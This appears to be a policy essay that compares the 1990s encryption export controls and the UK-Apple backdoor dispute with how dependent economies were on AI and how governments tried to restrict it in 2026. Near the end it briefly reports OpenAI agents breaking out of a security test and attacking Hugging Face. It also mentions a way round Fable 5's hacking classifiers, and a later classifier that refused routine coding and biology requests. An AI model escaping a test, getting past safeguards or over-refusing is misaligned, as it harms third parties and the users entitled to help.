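The Clinton administration then tried to allow strong encryption while keeping a way to decrypt messages. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in separate parts, which investigators with legal authority could combine. Clipper became a voluntary federal standard in 1994 but found few buyers. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys the American government held.

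In August 1995 the administration proposed easing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits, again on condition of escrow. In 1996 it gave the Commerce Department authority over most encryption exports, but the officials who handled them moved there too, so companies doubted that much would change. That autumn the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products quite freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea as escrow.

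The offer ended before its two years were up. In September 1998, when customers already expected 128-bit encryption, the government made 56-bit exports easier for everyone. It also allowed companies to sell stronger products to banks, insurers, health care companies and online merchants in 42 countries.

Vice President Al Gore announced the main loosening of the controls in September 1999, and the new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Key length no longer mattered much. A company had to submit a widely sold product for one technical review, and could export it after thirty days if it heard nothing. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products built to protect large communications networks, because these were the systems it most wanted to intercept.

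### How online commerce changed the coalition

An exemption had long let banks buy encryption of any strength for moving money, because officials agreed that the financial system needed protection. Banks had also been the main customers for encryption, so the exemption satisfied the users with the most reason to object to the controls.

Online commerce made it hard to keep treating bank transfers differently from ordinary business messages, because shops, manufacturers and their customers were now sending each other payment details that needed the same protection. Banks were also losing patience. According to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*, the NSA rebuffed their attempts to use Triple-DES, which applies the DES cipher three times. In July 1996, Vice President Gore still insisted that industry accept key escrow before he would loosen the controls.

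Members of Congress began introducing bills to relax the controls in 1996. None came close to the votes needed to override a presidential veto, but in 1999 one passed all five House committees that considered it. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The administration changed the regulations itself, avoiding a law that would have taken away its power to decide.

Support for the controls was also weakening within the government. Officials defended them in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals came to suit police with court orders more than intelligence agencies that intercept foreign traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau think the agencies then lost interest in the fight. Meanwhile, the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough for them only if companies could sell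 the same product abroad.

### What the controls cost

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine the policy. In May 1996 the council's panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Critics had expected the panel to back the administration, because thirteen of its sixteen members had received security clearances and many were former officials. The panel wanted 56-bit DES products to be easy to export, but it advised that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated" (quoted in Gilmore, 1996, *NRC Cryptography Report*).

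The panel had trouble with the industry's claims about lost sales, which differed enormously:

| Organisation | Estimate | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 because companies could not freely sell DES-strength software abroad |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Possible yearly loss on encryption products by 2000 |
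| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Possible yearly loss on the computer systems sold with them |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as lost revenue. If a foreign company rejects a $1 million computer system because its encryption, worth $50,000, is too weak, the seller loses the full $1 million, but only if the buyer would otherwise have chosen that system. This was hard to establish, because customers often had several reasons for rejecting a product and did not explain them. Some never invited an American company to bid. Revenue "at risk" is an upper limit on the loss, since many customers would buy the weaker product anyway. The panel could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought even the lowest figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, would soon grow.

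The industry also argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners already had encryption. Trusted Information Systems, an American computer security company, had counted 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones comparable in quality. It had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products in its survey and knew the rest from brochures. When the panel read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found serious weaknesses in the products, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. But the panel had no reason to think American security products were better on average.

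Most of the foreign products were separate security programs, which few people install. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. American companies accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales, so the controls weakened security in the products most people used. In this respect, the world's reliance on American software made the restriction more effective.

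### Did dependence end the controls?

Foreign competition was therefore a weak argument in 1996 if it meant products already on sale, but a stronger one as a fear about the future. The National Research Council noted that lock-in favours whoever sells business software first. This gave American sellers a reason to fight the controls before encryption was widely used. Other governments' policies had a more direct effect after the main relaxation of US controls. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States followed within weeks.

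A lawsuit put pressure on the rules for source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program online without a licence, and he claimed that the constitution protected it as speech. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996 and an appeals court later agreed, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the 2000 regulations made the case moot before it could do so. The lawsuit helps explain why those regulations required little more than notifying the government about freely published source code. It explains less about their treatment of commercial products, which companies mostly sold in machine-readable form while keeping the source code secret.

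Encryption software was so easy to copy that the export rules looked absurd. In 1994 officials let a cryptography textbook leave the country but required a licence for a disk containing the same programs. Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, used keys far longer than the rules allowed, and a grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT's press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not object. In one letter the State Department suggested that a website could comply by putting its encryption software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes.

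Still, people could already copy software in 1992, and for years that did not defeat the policy. A determined spy or criminal could get strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their computer, and large companies would not break the law to supply anything stronger. Open-source software, which programmers in many countries write together, later weakened the controls because the government had no single company to license.

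Dependence seems the best explanation for the timing of the main retreat, if it includes dependence that people expected but did not yet have. In 1996 the National Research Council found that encryption was not widely used in the United States or abroad, and it could not tell how much of this was due to the controls and how much to indifference. But businesses were planning for online trade that could not work safely without encryption. The demand they expected arrived, unlike the demand for plutonium that Japan had planned for. The retreat was also easy for the government, because it could be made by changing a regulation that applied mainly to American companies, and because the agencies that lost were not voters or employers.

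In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) attributes the failure of the controls to a loss of consensus. In 1979 the NSA began discussing its concerns with academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited national security review of research. As commercial uses of encryption grew, officials did not keep up that engagement, and companies felt shut out of decisions that affected them. Vermeer takes this as a warning for attempts to control AI software.

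Better consultation might have produced a less clumsy policy, but it probably would not have saved the 40-bit limit. By 1996, companies wanted encryption that nobody could break, and the government wanted to be able to break it. The 1979 agreement had been easier to reach because hardly anyone was losing sales then, so consensus broke down partly because commercial need grew. The controls were partly effective, however. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, say the controls held back the use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force.

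### The ciphers that stayed behind

Many servers still accepted the weak ciphers fifteen years after the end of the controls that had required them. Engineers had written these "export-grade" options into internet standards so that American and foreign software could communicate. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, known as FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick the two computers into using an export-grade key, then break it and read or alter the traffic. Both flaws involved 512-bit keys, the longest the 1992 rules allowed for agreeing on a secret by public-key methods, which need much longer keys than ordinary encryption.

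Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to weaknesses disclosed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. These flaws also exposed Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. Governments could repeal the limit quickly, but the systems already built around it would take longer to replace.

### Britain and Europe in 2025 and 2026

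Governments still want access to encrypted data. In March 2025 the French National Assembly rejected a proposal to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access. That November, European Union governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages from their negotiating position on a law against child sexual abuse.

Britain has gone further, with a 2016 law that lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the technical means to hand over data. Early in 2025 the government gave Apple such an order covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional service that encrypts backups, photos and notes so that even Apple cannot read them. Apple refused to build a way in, and in February it stopped offering the service to new British users. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, Apple therefore keeps the keys to those users' data and can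 answer valid legal requests for it. iMessages remain encrypted.

The American government, which had once promoted the Clipper chip, objected to Britain's order to Apple because it could expose Americans' data. The director of national intelligence called the order a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy (TechRadar, *Court confirms Apple is suing UK government over encryption backdoor request*). Britain dropped the demand later in 2025 after months of talks with Washington, then reportedly issued another that applied only to British users. Apple challenged the new order in July 2026 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted*). Among other objections, Apple argues that the law does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers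 (Digitec, *iCloud backdoor*).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government must admit it had given Apple an order. Newsbomb's *Apple* notes that the ruling was about secrecy, not whether the order was lawful. The government does not have to withdraw the order, and new British users still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reports that the tribunal expects to hold a final hearing in 2027.

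## How much economies and households depend on AI in 2026

The software companies that fought encryption controls in 1996 were mostly defending a market they expected to have, and much of the dependence on AI is similar. Investors have committed trillions of dollars to AI, but most firms and households that use it still use it lightly. Investors, firms and households also stand to lose from different restrictions. A limit on new data centres would hurt investors and builders immediately, but households would notice little unless the tools they already use became worse or more expensive. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

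### AI's share of economic growth

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists infer its contribution from broader categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Each category includes spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

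They then have to subtract imports, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $70 million on foreign chips and servers. The accounts add $100 million of investment and subtract $70 million of imports, so GDP rises by the $30 million spent on American work and materials. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reported that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. This is a misreading, because the same equipment is also added to GDP as investment or as stock waiting to be installed, which cancels out the subtraction.

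Estimates of AI's share of economic growth vary widely, depending on how economists treat imports and how broadly they define AI spending. Gizmodo and Fortune (2026) reported several estimates for 2025. For 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives an estimate from Federal Reserve economists, and NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* gives one from Bloomberg Economics. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, calculates the share in three ways.

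| Period | AI's share of American growth | What the estimate counts | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 92% | All investment in information-processing equipment and software | Jason Furman, Harvard |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 39% | AI-related investment | Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 12% (0.3 of 2.5 points) | AI-related sectors | Pantheon |
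| 2025 | "Basically zero" | AI investment | Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35% (0.73 of 2.1 points) | Software, data centres, power and computers, less net computer imports | Soto and colleagues |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% | All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | Knightley |
| Same | 44% | Computers and software only | Knightley |
| Same | 36% | Computers, software and data centres, less net imports of computers and chips | Knightley |
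| Year to September 2026 | About half | AI-related investment | Bloomberg Economics |

The best estimate for the first half of 2026 is about a third. The two figures that support it use similar categories, so their agreement does not confirm that the categories are right.

The share also changes a lot from quarter to quarter. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that computer and software investment added about as much to that growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, so the direct net contribution was close to zero in the economy's fastest quarter for three years.

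Without AI, the economy might have lost less than a third of its growth, because some of the money, electricians and power that went into data centres would have gone elsewhere. Knightley reports that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres also crowded out home building, though Knightley blames high mortgage rates and house prices for the weakness in housing.

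A sudden stop in AI investment could do more damage than its share of growth suggests, because investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Suppose AI investment equals 2 per cent of GDP and half of it pays for imports. If it rises by 50 per cent in a year, the domestic half adds 0.5 points to growth. If it then stays at the new level, it adds nothing the following year, and if it falls back to the old level, it subtracts about 0.5 points. A government that froze construction at its current pace would therefore end AI investment's contribution to growth, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

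### Share prices and debt

In early 2026 the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $646 billion on buildings and equipment that year, Fortune reported. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone were planning to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. NDTV reports that investors expect the four to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. These totals include much besides AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since Amazon also owns warehouses. But the totals leave out some of the data centres these companies lease.

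The companies used to pay for this expansion out of profits, but they now borrow heavily as well. Debt issued for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October, according to the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as summarised in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). It made up nearly a third of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, compared with less than 6 per cent three years earlier. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), seven technology companies had also taken on more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and the utilities that supply them.

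These debts add lenders to the group that would lose from a restriction on AI. A bank that has lent against a half-built data centre wants it finished and rented out, whether or not the bank uses AI. Some of the demand for chips and computing may also be weaker than it looks, because chipmakers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on their investors' products.

The stock market has also become more exposed to AI. *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-linked companies made up nearly 45 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about 25 per cent in 2022. That share overstates how much of the market depends on AI, because a company such as Microsoft would still sell office software without it.

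People tend to spend more when their shares rise in value. Knightley notes that American households' financial assets grew by $33 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to about $500 billion over the period, or $144 billion a year (0.44 per cent of GDP). His estimate would be higher if he used 2.6 cents, the average for earlier years in the Federal Reserve paper he starts from. However, AI did not cause all of the increase in wealth. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites a larger estimate, by Bigot and Espic, that greater wealth accounted for about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025.

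A fall in share prices has begun to test this effect. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 closed more than 10 per cent below its October record, with AI companies leading the fall (The New Indian Express, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*). *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about whether AI spending can last, rising interest rates and the prospect of tighter regulation. The strong third-quarter spending figures predate the fall.

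### What firms would lose

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent of firms said yes. It then began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. On the new question it rose to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. About two-thirds of the apparent increase from 10 to 22 per cent came with the change of wording.

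The Census figure gives small and large firms the same weight, and large firms are more likely to use AI. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI as of August 2025. Soto and colleagues warn that use remains shallow even where many firms report it. One of their sources, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. More than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

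Experiments have found larger gains on particular tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. Soto and colleagues looked for similar gains across the economy by comparing industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but it was already growing faster there before generative AI, so the difference is not evidence that AI raised productivity.

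The experiments show larger gains than the industry figures partly because AI speeds up tasks that take only part of the working week. If AI saves a programmer 30 per cent of the time spent writing code, and writing code takes a fifth of the week, it saves 6 per cent of the week. The firm gains less if colleagues then take longer to check the code. Soto and colleagues add that new general-purpose technologies have usually taken years to show up in productivity figures, so the lack of a clear effect from AI in 2026 is weak evidence about its effect in 2030.

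Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the capabilities they can use are modest. He complains that the bank he uses still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a transfer of funds. Such a bank could give up generative AI with little trouble. Software companies would find that much harder, because writing code is among the most common uses of AI and teams have begun to organise their work around it.

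### What households would lose

Rubinton and Patro report that 55 per cent of Americans used generative AI as of August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said in October 2025 that 800 million people worldwide used it every week. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI's researchers and outside economists, classified more than 70 per cent of consumers' messages as unrelated to work.

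Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Across about 130 million households, that comes to between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion a year. The true figure is probably higher, because bank records may show subscriptions bought through a phone's app store as payments to Apple or Google, but it would still be tiny compared with investment in AI.

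Spending on AI is a poor measure of what people would lose without it, since most users have free versions. GDP has the same problem because it counts products mainly at their price, so a free chatbot that saves someone an hour a week adds almost nothing to it directly. Economists try to measure the missing value by asking people whether they would give up a product for a month in exchange for varying sums of money. If half of users would accept $40 and half would refuse, the typical user values a month's access at about $40.

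In the Wall Street Journal in 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that users of generative AI would want to be paid an average of $98 to go without it for a month. For 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or a third of one per cent of US GDP in 2024. More people use AI now and the tools are better, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

Such surveys can greatly exaggerate a loss. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, more than half of the median personal income. Loss aversion raises the answers, and people can easily name a large sum when nobody will hold them to the choice. Researchers can reduce this second problem by paying some participants to give up the service and checking that they do. A few people who ask for enormous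 amounts can also raise the average substantially.

Respondents may also value access only because everyone else has it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave together. A student who uses AI mainly to keep up with classmates might likewise prefer that everyone stop. A ban would then harm that student much less than the survey suggests.

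A question about going without AI for one month probably understates how much someone who has built a business around it would lose if it were gone for good. Still, the $98 estimate implies that most people's dependence on AI is fairly modest, and they could go back to using search engines and doing more of the work themselves.

### When the tools fail or disappear

Failures and withdrawals of AI tools offer more direct evidence of dependence than surveys. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied outages of the customer-support assistant and found that agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before they got it. The agents had apparently learned from its suggestions, which reduced the harm from losing it.

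Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They reported that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 European programmers, they found instead that experienced Italians did fewer routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was only four months old and far weaker than current tools, so neither analysis is much evidence of how a ban would affect programmers now.

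Other studies have found that people perform worse once they lose the tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before they began using AI. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

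Users can also become attached to a particular model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, known for its warm manner, with the more capable GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The protesters had a substitute in the same app that was better at most tasks, so their reaction is stronger evidence of loss aversion than of dependence.

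### Who depends on AI now, and who may later

AI companies' share prices matter more to many Americans than AI tools do. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has about $45,000 in AI-linked companies, by Goldman's count. If those shares fell by a third, the saver would lose $15,000, equal to nearly thirteen years of access to generative AI at $98 a month. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article, predicts that a crash would hit retirement savings and consumer confidence. But the direct losses would be very uneven, because the top fifth of households by income hold 72 per cent of American wealth and the bottom three-fifths hold 15 per cent, according to Knightley.

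The industry therefore already has powerful defenders, though most households would lose little by going without its product. Lenders and chipmakers have large sums at stake and are few enough to organise, so they fit Mancur Olson's description of an effective lobby. AI is a weaker source of local jobs, since a finished data centre employs few people, and many workers see it as a threat. Employers cited AI in 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 per cent of the total, though some may have blamed AI to impress investors. Knightley takes these figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs.

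Japan's plutonium programme is the closest parallel among the historical cases, because its supporters also defended expensive plants by pointing to a future need, which never came. The expectation of a future need is more plausible for AI, because AI already has hundreds of millions of users and plutonium fuel never did. But the sums invested in AI are evidence of what investors believe, and a restriction in 2026 would mostly disappoint investors rather than take away something people already rely on.

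This could change quickly if the alternatives to AI decay. Soto and colleagues warn that if AI takes over the tasks firms usually give to beginners, young workers will miss the experience they need to become skilled. Early evidence suggests that firms using AI are hiring fewer junior staff, though not generally dismissing those they have. A law firm that stops training juniors in 2026 would still have experienced lawyers to fall back on in 2030. By 2045 many of them would have retired, leaving few people at the firm who had learned to do the work without AI.

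## Attempts to restrict or slow advanced AI in 2026

In June 2026 an order from the American government led a leading AI company to withdraw its two newest models. The government lifted the order eighteen days later. Dependence on the models is unlikely to explain the reversal, because hardly anyone had had time to rely on them. Nor does the reversal prove that governments can no longer restrict AI.

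### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and used smaller AI programs called classifiers to block any request that appeared to seek help with hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

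On Friday afternoon the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The company faced criminal and civil penalties for violations. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

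The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The encryption controls of the 1990s also worked through export rules and affected Americans. But encryption software ran on users' own computers, and nobody could recall the copies. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so one letter to the company was enough to withdraw it worldwide the same day. A government could not withdraw an "open-weight" model this way, because anyone can download and run it.

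The order was also legally doubtful because of the way people use these models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, a power it had apparently never used. Export-control experts told Reuters that AI companies generally don't export their models. Customers use them over the internet, and the regulations do not cover remote access. Anthropic complied but argued against the order.

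### The objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had reacted to a narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that no company could release a new model if this justified a recall. It later reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but many outside specialists agreed.

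Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and said defenders needed such models to fix flaws before attackers found them. They wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

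Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. They are at least in tension. If other models were almost as good at finding flaws, defenders lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. If Fable 5 was much better, defenders lost more, but the government also had more reason to worry about attackers.

The sudden withdrawal also caused practical problems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies could face interruptions if their software called the new models automatically. Older Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but some companies would have to check their contracts and data policies before switching. Some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch" for technology that Europeans used, and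 that Europe needed its own.

### Why the order ended

Fortune (2026) reported that American officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June the officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

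Lutnick said he lifted the order because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restrictive than before for routine coding and basic biology questions.

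This is weak evidence that dependence forces governments to reverse restrictions, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A company that used Opus 4.8 on 8 June could return to it on 13 June with the same staff and much the same working methods. Sri Lankan farmers had no such alternative when their government banned synthetic fertiliser. The protests over Fable 5 may have hastened the end of the order, but the government obtained new safeguards and promises before lifting it.

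It is less clear how much safety improved. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier removed little danger. In that case, the government may have wanted a respectable way to end an order it had issued hastily. That would still not make dependence the cause, since officials could regret a poorly designed order even if nobody relied on the product.

Anthropic's need for investors may have made the restriction more effective. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a quarrel with the government or the risk of another shutdown could obstruct the sale. Large investments usually give an industry reason to fight restrictions, but here they also gave a company reason to settle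 quickly with the government.

A separate dispute gives better evidence about users who had already built AI into their work. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" early in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven, a military data system. But it could turn to other AI suppliers, so the episode is evidence about dependence on one company rather than on AI.

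### Reviews before release

The government kept its new influence over releases after it lifted the order. An executive order of early June had already set up a voluntary framework for companies to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. It released them more widely in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

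In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the June order before a congressional committee. He said that letters like Lutnick's did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said that companies that ignored the voluntary framework now knew about the "tools at our disposal", S&P Global reported. Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

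A review before release delays the company's revenue and makes customers wait a few weeks for an improvement, but it takes away nothing they already use. An order to withdraw Opus 4.8, which many businesses had already built into their software, would have tested the government's power much more.

### The companies ask for brakes

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to coordinate a slowdown later and were not asking for an immediate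 one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the companies wanted help. Even if two companies would both prefer to slow down together, each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rival, and one that carries on while its rival slows down gains ground. An agreement solves the problem only if each company can check that the other is keeping to it.

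The companies did stop some work on their own in the following weeks. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's first response, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's precautions. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's later decisions, and ETV Bharat reported the delay at Meta.

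| Company | When it became public | What it stopped or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier types of training for several weeks |
| Meta | 15 September | The launch of its Muse agent |
| OpenAI | Late September | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, until it had better safeguards |
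| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Each company could end its pause whenever it chose, so these pauses were not binding limits. Most existing products stayed on sale. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. The pauses show that companies under heavy pressure from investors can still delay new models for safety reasons, but not that a company would withdraw a product that earned most of its revenue.

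In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress much faster, and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

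The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it permanently, with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step was legally harder, and Amodei said parts of it would need government support.

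He was not proposing to stop training models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought the proposal far too weak and called for an indefinite international halt to frontier development. Other critics suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a company can have a commercial motive for seeking restrictions and still be right about the danger.

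### Why Washington and Beijing refused

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within hours. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that he also said "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that he has called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax".

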